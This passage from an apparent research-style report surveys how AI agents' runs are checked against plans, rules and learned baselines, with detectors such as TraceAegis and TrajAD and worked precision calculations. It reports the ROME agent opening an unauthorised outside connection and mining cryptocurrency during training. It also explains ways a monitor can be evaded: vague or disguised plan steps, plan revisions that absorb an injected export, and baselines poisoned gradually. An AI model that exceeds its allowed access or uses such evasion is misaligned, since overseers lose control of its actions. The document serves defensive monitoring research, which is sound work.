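Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents depart from their plans, and their experiments best support habit from training. With no plan at all, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of the standard sequence, while the two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. Habit could also override an instruction. Devstral-small often wrote its reproduction test before the patch even when its plan put the patch first.

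Another likely cause is the length of the run. The plan is near the start of a record that fills up with file contents and error messages, and the model chooses each action mainly from what has just happened. Reminders of the plan made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely and made little difference to how closely the other three models did, but all four fixed more bugs when reminded. The researchers also suspect that models sometimes skip steps because they saw the solution in training, and that training that rewards quick results encourages shortcuts.

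Some departures were sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs, where the bug report probably already showed where the fault was, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but each fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Much of that was luck, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after the researchers allowed for this. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have remembered the fix from training.

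Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance with the plan is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". They still think compliance is worth measuring during a run, because a departure may mean that the agent needs a reminder or a better plan. A mistaken reminder does little harm, so this use can tolerate far more false alarms than a monitor that alerts a security team.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

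A bug-fixing plan can be the same for every bug, but most agents do more varied work and have to plan each task separately. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how well agents keep to such plans. A model wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the checker could score matched an action, in the declared order.

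The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs. The table gives the percentage of runs that kept to their plan, first for all runs and then by number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
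| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
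| | Gemma-4-26B | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

Between 12% and 68% of runs kept to their plan, depending on the model and the benchmark. These were also ordinary tasks, so a monitor that flagged every run that departed from its plan would have had a false alarm rate of 32% to 88%. Many of the flagged runs would have been successful. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B completed 54% of its tasks but kept to its plan in 24% of the runs the checker scored.

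Longer plans failed more often, partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent had a 90% chance of carrying out each step as planned, independently of the others, it would complete 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans. The actual decline was often steeper. One possible reason is that the agents could take at most 24 steps in the environment, so some may have run out before finishing a long plan. Some of the figures for the longest plans also come from very few runs.

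The checker allows any number of extra actions between the planned ones. This suits a study of whether agents do what they said they would do, but extra actions are the most important ones for a safety monitor to detect. A support agent that carried out its four planned steps in order, but exported the customer table between two of them, would pass the check.

If the checker also failed runs for extra actions, even more harmless runs would fail. In one ALFWorld run from Oota and colleagues, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. There were two countertops and the mug was on the second, so the agent made one more stop than it had planned. An alignment with standard penalties counts that extra stop as heavily as an unplanned export.

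People also disagree about whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore rough. Four broad phases of bug-fixing are much easier to recognise than the steps of a plan that an agent has written in its own words.

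The three models are small or mid-sized and much weaker than the strongest systems available when the study came out. Stronger agents may keep to their plans better, but they also get longer tasks, and plan length made a large difference in this study.

### Rules instead of a sequence

Many departures wouldn't matter to anyone, such as a second query or an extra stop at a countertop. An overseer can avoid flagging them by writing down only the requirements that do matter. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do this with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before, after or eventually. One of their examples is

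G(search → F cite)

which means that whenever the agent searches, it must cite something later. Rules can also refer to the contents of tool calls, for example by requiring the agent to write back every file it reads. Each rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

For the support agent, an overseer might write "query the database before sending a reply" and "draft a reply before sending it", each with a weight of 1, and "never export a table" with a weight of 3. The run with the export breaks only the last rule and scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The harmless run breaks only the drafting rule and scores 0.8. These scores finally put the two runs in the right order, and the repeated query doesn't lower the score because no rule covers it.

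Without the rule about exports, though, the run that copied the customer table would score a perfect 1, because rules like these permit everything their author didn't think of. An alignment, by contrast, lowers the score for anything the plan leaves out. The overseer could add a rule that limits the agent to a list of approved tools, but then a harmless run that needs another tool would raise a flag again.

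Rules also differ in when a monitor can check them. A monitor can check "never export a table" before each tool call and block the export, but it can't tell that the agent has broken "every search must lead to a citation" until the run is over, because the citation might still come.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with arithmetic tools, where they knew the correct sequence of calls and could generate the rules from it automatically. Average compliance with the rules ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, and every model did worst on the order of its calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time, but its average compliance was 0.74 and it passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez think that models take shortcuts when following the procedure is laborious, for example by making several calls at once instead of one after another. Larger models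 did not always comply better. Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.83, while a Qwen model with 80 billion scored 0.87.

Outside a benchmark, experts in each field would have to write the rules by hand. Elkoussy and Perez did not study how often those experts would make mistakes, or how those mistakes would affect the scores.

### When the source code is the plan

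For ordinary software, a plan can be derived from the source code, so nobody has to write one. In 2001 the computer scientists David Wagner and Drew Dean proposed using a program's source code to work out which sequences of system calls it could make. A system call is a request to the operating system, for instance to open a file. A monitor can then flag any call that the code doesn't permit at that point.

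An ordinary program can't depart from its own code, so if it makes a call that the code rules out, an intruder has almost certainly taken control of it. Harmless runs never do this, so flagging such calls produces no false alarms in principle. The method needs access to the source code and assumes that the program doesn't rewrite itself as it runs.

An AI agent has source code too, but in an open-ended agent the code is mostly a loop that gets the next tool call from the model, carries it out and repeats. This code permits any sequence of the available tools, so a monitor based on it would never flag anything. The agent's behaviour comes from the model and the text it has just read, so an email can redirect an agent mid-run, much as rewriting the code would redirect an ordinary program.

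Comparing a run with a plan still works for agents with a fixed workflow. If the developers' code always looks up the sender, then checks the order, and uses the model only to word the reply, the code supplies the plan. This makes the agent's steps predictable but gives it less freedom.

### Who writes the plan, and who can change it

People can write plans for recurring work, but even companies with settled routines often lack a usable plan. Rehse and colleagues say that conformance checking is still uncommon in practice partly because it depends on process models, which may not exist. A fixed sequence is also a poor standard when there are several good ways to do a task. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which comparison with a reference sequence penalised valid runs that took another route.

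The agent can write the plan itself, but its record doesn't always contain one. Jia and colleagues examined records from three agent systems and found no explicit plan in those from two of the systems.

An agent can faithfully follow a bad plan, so Jia and colleagues score the quality of a plan separately from adherence to it. The distinction matters more for a safety monitor, because an agent that intends to copy the customer table can put "back up customer records" in its plan as step three. The export then matches the plan and the fitness is 1. A vague step such as "gather the necessary data" would cover the export just as well. A person or a semantic monitor therefore has to read the plan and decide whether the task calls for it. A plan is much shorter than a run, and a reviewer can read it before the agent has done anything.

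Even a good plan may have to change, because tools fail and objects aren't always where the agent expects them. Oota and colleagues also tested agents that could revise the rest of their plan after each step, using software that took them through the plan one step at a time. On ALFWorld, agents with a fixed plan completed every step of it in 54% to 73% of tasks. Agents that could revise their plan completed every step in 100% of tasks with all three models, yet they still failed 34% to 45% of the tasks. A monitor that compared each run with the latest version of the plan would have flagged none of the revising agents' runs.

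Allowing revisions also lets an attacker add steps to the plan. Suppose the support agent writes its four-step plan before opening a ticket that contains hidden instructions to export the customer table. If the agent can revise its plan, it adds the export, and its run then matches the revised plan. If the overseer freezes the original plan, the export counts as an inserted step. But comparing runs with a frozen plan also flags the agent that fetches 4,000 records after reading about a product recall. In both cases, something the agent read during the run prompted the extra step.

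As a compromise, the agent can propose a change to its plan and somebody else can approve it, as a pilot needs a controller's agreement before taking a detour. The monitor then compares the new plan with the old one and passes on only the difference. An agent that reconsiders its plan after every step could send several such requests in a single task, and most would be for harmless changes, such as checking a second countertop.

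## How is an AI agent's run compared with normal behaviour, and what do such detectors catch?

When nobody can supply a usable plan, a monitor can compare a run with records of earlier runs. Harmless variation then causes fewer false alarms, because a second database query counts as normal once the records contain enough examples of it. But somebody has to collect the records and be confident that they contain no attacks, and the records go out of date whenever the agent or its work changes.

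### From users to system calls

Denning's 1987 paper, the source of the assumption that attacks involve abnormal use, also described how a monitor could measure abnormality. In one of Denning's models, the monitor tracks a measure of a user's behaviour, such as the number of failed logins in an hour, and flags any new value more than d standard deviations from the mean of past values. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values in any distribution lie that far from the mean, or 6.25% when d = 4. This is a weak guarantee, since it still allows 62 flags for every thousand harmless measurements.

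People are also hard to profile, because they install new software and change their working habits. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore profiled programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded the system calls made by programs with full privileges, which can do the most damage and behave fairly consistently. For each call, they noted which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. The residual for a new run is the share of its pairs of calls that aren't in the record.

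The same method works on tool calls. Suppose the record contains one normal run of the customer-support agent, "read ticket, query database, draft reply, send reply", and the monitor looks up to three steps ahead. A run of L steps with a lookahead of k contains

k × (L − (k + 1)/2)

pairs, which comes to six here. The run that adds "export table" after the query has nine pairs, and only two of them are in the record. The other seven either involve the export or are familiar pairs that are now one step further apart. The mismatch rate is therefore 7/9, or 78%. The harmless run that queries the database twice and skips the draft has three mismatches out of six, or 50%.

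This method ranks these two runs correctly, whereas fitness reversed their order. It also improves with more data. Once the record includes the harmless run, a repeat of that run has no mismatches, while the run with the export still has seven. But the method ignores tool arguments, so it would miss an export made with the ordinary query tool, as would an alignment that uses only tool names.

Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages designed to cover its normal behaviour, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the record. Other common programs differed clearly from this record, with mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% for sequences of six calls. The method also detected several common break-ins, but the researchers expected it to have difficulty detecting an intruder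 who used a legitimate password to pose as another user.

The behaviour of the mail program Sendmail varied much less than expected. An open-ended agent is less predictable, so its record must include far more runs to cover its normal behaviour.

### Why an outlier is not yet an attack

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them. To explain this, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only examples of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that these examples never cover all normal activity, so the detector flags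 some of it by mistake.

Mistakes also do more harm in security than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be disastrous.

Sommer and Paxson's best-known point is about the step from "unusual" to "attack", which they call the semantic gap. Bridging it requires information about what the site does and allows, which the detector doesn't have. They advised aiming anomaly detection at a narrow, well-defined threat and finding out why it flags what it flags, rather than rejecting the method.

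Three recent detectors for AI agents address this gap in different ways, and all three rely on some context to do it.

### TraceAegis: the order of calls, then their meaning

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from a log of tool calls. The log contains each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, but not the agent's instructions or its reasoning, which a company may not be able to see.

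One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It gets a list of symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. To avoid treating either order as abnormal, TraceAegis assigns every tool to a level. Each tool starts at the earliest position it occupies in any normal run, and TraceAegis then adjusts the levels until no normal run goes back from a later level to an earlier one. In this example, the keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and all the departments on the third. TraceAegis can then split the run into two short paths, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

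A language model then turns these paths into rules. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as conditions for an orthopaedic visit.

TraceAegis checks each new run in two steps. It first flags the run if any of its short paths has never occurred before. If all the paths are familiar, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules, for example whether the patient sent to psychiatry had a symptom that normally leads there. The first check, which covers order, is context-free. The second depends on what words mean, but it still measures the run against past runs and takes no account of what the agent is trying to achieve.

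The researchers tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they collected 1,300 normal runs and created 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool outputs. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The published scores imply that each test set contained 300 normal runs, so half the runs in each were abnormal. The false alarm rates in this table are calculated from the published precision using that split.

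| Language model used | Hospital: detected | Hospital: false alarms | Purchasing: detected | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

The large differences in false alarms show how much the detector relies on its language model. Unfamiliar sequences were easier to catch. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 of them with all five models, compared with between 64 and 130 out of 150 for familiar sequences.

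The learned rules helped a great deal with those familiar sequences. In the purchasing runs, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the 150 without TraceAegis and 130 with its rules. One abnormal run sent a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division, although the services division handles audits. A language model can't be expected to know how a particular company divides its purchasing, but this can be learned from past runs.

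A detector that checked only order would miss every abnormal run with a familiar sequence, so it could catch at most about half of the abnormal runs in these tests. Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested a version without the behavioural rules, which still caught 92% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs with either of two models. That version must have judged content some other way, so its score doesn't show what order alone can do. Removing the levels did more damage. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than tossing a coin, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments.

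The team also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for security flaws at a technology company. Staff altered its runs, for example by making it write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 runs with altered sequences. All 140 were abnormal, so this result doesn't show how often TraceAegis flags normal runs by mistake.

All these agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. A coding agent might instead read a file, edit it and read it again. The reading and editing tools would then have to share a level, because no normal run may return to an earlier level. If most tools shared one level, the order check would do little more than flag tools that the agent had never used before.

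### Trajectory Guard: a badly formed plan, or the wrong plan for the task

Advani's Trajectory Guard, a detector for agents' plans, starts by turning the task and each step of the plan into an embedding. The simplest way to look for outliers is then to average the step embeddings and check whether the average is unusual. This worked badly because one bad step in a plan of ten moves the average by only a tenth of the difference between that step and a normal one. The best of three standard methods that used averages reached an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision P and the detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

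Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order and compresses the plan into 128 numbers. One part of the network tries to rebuild the original steps from those numbers. As with the ship tracks in the maritime study, it rebuilds strange sequences less accurately than ordinary ones. Another part compresses the task into 128 numbers of its own. During training, each task and its own plan move closer together, while plans for other tasks move away. The quantity that training reduces is

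total error = task mismatch + 0.5 × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error ignores the task, so it is the more context-free of the two measures, although it still uses the meaning of each step. On the same validation data, the reconstruction error alone gave an F1 score of 0.75, the task mismatch alone gave 0.82, and the two together gave 0.92. Comparing a plan with its task therefore helped considerably, but the detector still can't identify what is wrong with a plan.

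The network learned from 5,752 good plans, but Advani chose the threshold using separate data that included anomalies. GPT-5 created these anomalies, and most of those in the test set, by inserting one to three wrong steps into good plans. In one music task, the altered plan closes the music app halfway through. The test set had 1,000 good plans and 836 altered ones, so 46% were anomalous. Trajectory Guard detected 91% of the altered plans with 94% precision, which means it wrongly flagged about 5% of the good plans.

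The full test set was 83% anomalous, because it also included 3,802 cases from a security benchmark and 184 failures of multi-agent systems. The detector flagged 86% of the security cases and 92% of the multi-agent failures. Neither collection contained normal cases, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

Advani acknowledges that testing on anomalies written by a language model risks circularity. GPT-5 was told to insert steps that were logically inconsistent with the plan, and the detector then looked for inconsistency. An agent hiding a theft would try to choose steps that fit the plan. F1 also fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more, because the detector compresses every plan into 128 numbers, which made long correct plans harder to rebuild.

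Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It checks a plan in 32 milliseconds, while the fastest language model in the comparison took 557. The most accurate language model, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 score than Trajectory Guard on the altered plans (0.95), but a company would choose Trajectory Guard if it needed to check every plan without slowing the agent down.

### TrajAD: learning from damaged runs

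Sommer and Paxson's point about training examples suggests also giving the detector examples of abnormal behaviour. Few labelled examples exist for agents, so *TrajAD* creates its own by damaging good runs.

Their program picks a step, usually somewhere in the middle of the run, and changes it. A language model then writes the rest of the run as if the change had happened. Some changes introduce faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others add a loop or a detour that wastes steps without affecting the result. A third group makes the task impossible or already complete, but the agent carries on. Because the program made the change, it can label exactly where each run went wrong. People who reviewed 500 of the cases agreed with the category 96.2% of the time and with the location 94.5% of the time.

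The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, exactly half of them anomalous. The team used most of it to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and kept 10% for testing. The trained model, TrajAD, caught 82% of the anomalous runs with a precision of 83%, which implies that it also flagged about one normal run in six. Before training, the same model caught 69%. Training helped much more with locating the error. TrajAD named the right step and described the problem well enough in 54% of cases, compared with 6% before training. Locating the error is useful for an agent that can go back to the step before it and try again.

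TrajAD also worked on a kind of task it had not been trained on. The team trained one version on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on simulated physical tasks. It detected anomalies almost as well as a version also trained on those tasks (F1 scores of 83.1 and 83.8 out of 100), though it was worse at locating them. But the same program had damaged the runs in every domain, so this test used new tasks with familiar kinds of damage. The detector may also have learned to recognise the style of the language model that completed the damaged runs.

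TrajAD is the least context-free of the three. It is a language model that reads the task, the agent's reasoning and its actions, so it counts as a semantic monitor, although it looks for faulty work rather than judging motive. None of its training anomalies were attacks. If the support agent exported the customer table while answering a question about a parcel, TrajAD might flag the export as an unnecessary step, but its training would give it no basis for rating the export as more serious than a needless detour in a household task.

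| Detector | How context-free it is | Share of test cases that were anomalous | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | The order check is context-free; the second check reads meaning | 50% | 71–97% |
| Trajectory Guard | It measures distances, but it reads the task and the meaning of each step | 46% for altered plans, 83% for the full set | 91% on altered plans |
| TrajAD | It is a trained language model that judges the whole run | 50% | 82% |

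The detection rates aren't comparable because each team created its own kind of anomaly. Precision would also be much lower in everyday use, where dangerous runs are far rarer.

### When normal behaviour changes

Forrest and colleagues expected each record of normal behaviour to be specific to a software version, its settings and the way people used it. They rebuilt the sendmail record for every configuration they tested. An AI agent changes more often and in more ways. Its developers may replace the language model, rewrite the program that connects the model to its tools, add tools or give the agent different work.

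Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, measured how much these changes matter for coding agents. They ran five combinations of model and agent program on the same 500 software bugs, for 2,500 runs in total. With the agent program OpenCode, the typical run took 14 steps with GPT-5.4, 17 with Opus 4.6 and 33 with GLM-5. Failed actions made up 17.6% of the typical run with GPT-5.4 and 4.4% with Opus 4.6. A company that switched between these models would have to replace its baseline, even if the tools and the bugs stayed the same.

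Changing the program around the model has a similar effect. GPT-5.4 made a median of 22 tool calls per task in OpenCode and 41 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. A monitor that flagged any run with more than 30 calls would flag fewer than half of the OpenCode runs but more than half of the Codex runs, even with the same model and tasks and no attack.

Thresholds also carried over poorly to new tasks. Shu and colleagues defined eight patterns that might indicate trouble and fixed their thresholds before testing them on a second, harder benchmark. A "search loop", for example, is ten or more searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. The table shows how often some of the patterns occurred on each benchmark.

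| Pattern | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 45% | 65% |
| Reading the same file again and again | 37% | 30% |
| No recognised test near the end of the run | 62% | 47% |
| Using a general command where a dedicated tool exists | 15% | 34% |
| Making at least five edits without recording a plan first | 10% | 30% |

These patterns describe poor working habits, not attacks, but a security monitor has the same problem. A flag that fires on 10% of harmless runs in one kind of work may fire on 30% in another. The meaning of a flag can also change. Four of the eight patterns clearly reversed their link with success. For instance, repeatedly reading a file and making edits that didn't last was more common in failed runs on the first benchmark and in successful runs on the second.

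Search loops remained more common in failed runs on both benchmarks, but 41% of the successful runs on the first benchmark also contained one, and that share rose with the difficulty of the bug. Shu and colleagues advise anyone who reuses their thresholds to check them on the new work first.

If an overseer lets the monitor update its baseline automatically, an attacker can gradually introduce harmful behaviour until it counts as normal. Freezing the baseline prevents this but causes many false alarms after every major change to the agent. TraceAegis adds relations between tools as it processes new runs and never removes old ones, so any attack that gets into its normal data stays there, as do workflows the company has since abandoned. Collecting a new baseline after each major change is probably safest, but someone has to check that the new runs are harmless, and the monitor has little to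 compare with until there are enough of them.

### What cloud monitors check, and the case of ROME

Cloud providers already sell monitoring that covers some of what agents do. Amazon's GuardDuty checks network traffic against lists of known malicious addresses. It also learns which requests each account normally makes and flags unusual ones. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which looks for suspicious logins by employees, can also flag agents that sign in far more often than usual or access resources they don't normally use. These services monitor account activity and network traffic, so they don't need to read an agent's task or reasoning. The same product often alerts customers to both departures from normal behaviour and known signs of attack.

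An existing security product of this sort exposed one of the clearest known cases of an agent acting outside its limits. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was building the agent, ROME, for coding and other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes the incident. ROME was going through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. It worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems.

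Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money.

The staff first treated this as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the actions responsible.

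ROME had made an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used some of the processors reserved for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of using tools freely under reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way for the agent to get a higher reward, but the team's account doesn't show that mining raised its score. The article also places the behaviour outside training, but the alerts came from the training servers and coincided with training episodes.

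Afterwards, the team created training tasks with hidden security hazards, together with example runs that handled them safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model.

The case supports context-free monitoring in one important respect. The firewall raised the alarm before anyone on the team suspected the agent, even though it had no information about ROME's tasks and did not interpret the agent's purpose. The team's other measurements, such as training curves, had not revealed the problem.

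The incident is weaker evidence for baselines, because the alerts were partly matches to known patterns. A security policy violation means that traffic broke a rule written in advance, and a firewall can recognise mining traffic because other mining programs have produced it before. An agent that did something harmful with no such rule or known pattern might not have set off these alerts, however unusual its behaviour was. The firewall also reported events that had already begun, and its alerts could not show that the agent was responsible. The staff found that out only by matching the alerts to detailed records of the agent's tool calls, which they could not have done with the firewall's logs alone.

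## How many flags are false when real threats are rare?

At least 46% of the cases used to test TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD were anomalies, but nearly all of an agent's everyday runs are harmless. The base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate determine how much this lowers precision, the share of flags that point to real danger.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a monitor checks N cases. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. There are N × b dangerous cases, and the monitor flags a share d of them, which makes N × b × d true flags. There are N × (1 − b) harmless cases, and it flags a share f of those, which makes N × (1 − b) × f false flags. Dividing the true flags by all the flags removes N:

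precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When danger is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends on how f compares with b × d. About half the flags are true if the two are equal, and about one in a hundred is true if f is a hundred times larger.

Most people ignore the base rate when they judge a result like this in their heads, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

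Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

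Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it far more. Counting ten records as one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day, so that rate produces 100 false alarms a day for at most two real intrusions. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and only secondarily by how many intrusions it recognises.

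Most of the detectors that researchers had tested by then missed the target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several had rates ten to a thousand times higher, including both statistical anomaly detectors in the comparison. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be true. Two methods trained on the system calls of privileged programs came close to the target, which fits what Forrest and colleagues found with sendmail.

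### A million runs a day

Nobody has measured the base rate of dangerous runs among AI agents, so the same calculation for agents has to use assumed numbers. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would produce 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of 0.09%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, checking them all would take more than 830 hours, or a full working day for about 100 people.

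Lowering the false alarm rate improves precision almost in proportion until the false flags no longer outnumber the true ones.

| False alarm rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Catching more of the dangerous runs would barely raise the monitor's precision. If it caught all ten and still wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, its precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.1%.

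Only about one in 990,000 of the runs the monitor leaves unflagged is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 of all runs. But somebody has to deal with 10,000 flags to get that benefit.

This is hard to see from test scores. A detector that scores 0.9 for both precision and detection on a test set of 100 dangerous and 100 harmless runs makes 90 true flags and 10 false ones, so its false alarm rate is 10%. Under the assumptions above, the same detector would make about 100,000 false flags a day and 9 true ones. Its precision would fall from 90% to 0.009%, or one true flag in about 11,000.

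An F1 score of 0.9 is even less informative, because detectors with the same score can have very different false alarm rates. A detector that catches all 100 dangerous runs and wrongly flags 22 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90, as does one that catches 82 dangerous runs and makes no false flags. The first would produce 220,000 false flags a day.

A small test can't show how many false flags a detector would produce in use. If a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless cases, we can be 95% confident only that its false flag rate is below about 3/n. For 100 cases that is 3%, which still allows 30,000 false flags a day if agents take a million harmless actions a day. Showing that the rate is below 9 in a million would take about 333,000 harmless runs with no false flags. The tests of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD each had between 300 and about 3,000 normal cases.

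### Spies, thieves and office workers

Companies and governments have long faced a similar problem with insider threats, people who use their access to harm the organisation they work for. Like an untrusted agent, such a person has authorised access, knows the routine and spends most of the day doing ordinary work.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a much-cited calculation for screening government employees. It assumes 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on the same scale as AUROC. The committee thought the polygraph could not achieve that accuracy.

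| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight spies. A test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. These figures are hypothetical and concern lie detection, but a behaviour monitor with the same error rates would have the same trade-off. The National Research Council judged both options unacceptable. It advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee.

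The most informative trials of monitoring on real behaviour are those of PRODIGAL, a research system built under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports tests on the records of about 5,500 people at an undisclosed company. Software on their computers logged file use, emails, printing, web browsing and other activity, at roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team (experts playing attackers) based scenarios on known cases and added the corresponding actions to real users' records. In the main scenario, three employees conspire to steal intellectual property and found a rival company. The researchers learned who the culprits were only after running their detectors. Planted activity affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (a user-day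 is everything one person did in one day).

One of the best detectors did not target any particular crime. It compared each measure of a person's day with the same measure on that person's other days. It also generated artificial days by drawing each measure independently, so an artificial day might combine a lot of copying with almost no file activity. A classifier learned to tell real days from artificial ones, and the detector used the result to estimate how improbable each day was. Another detector looked specifically for someone leading a small group of thieves. The researchers ranked all the user-days in a month by score and counted the planted ones near the top.

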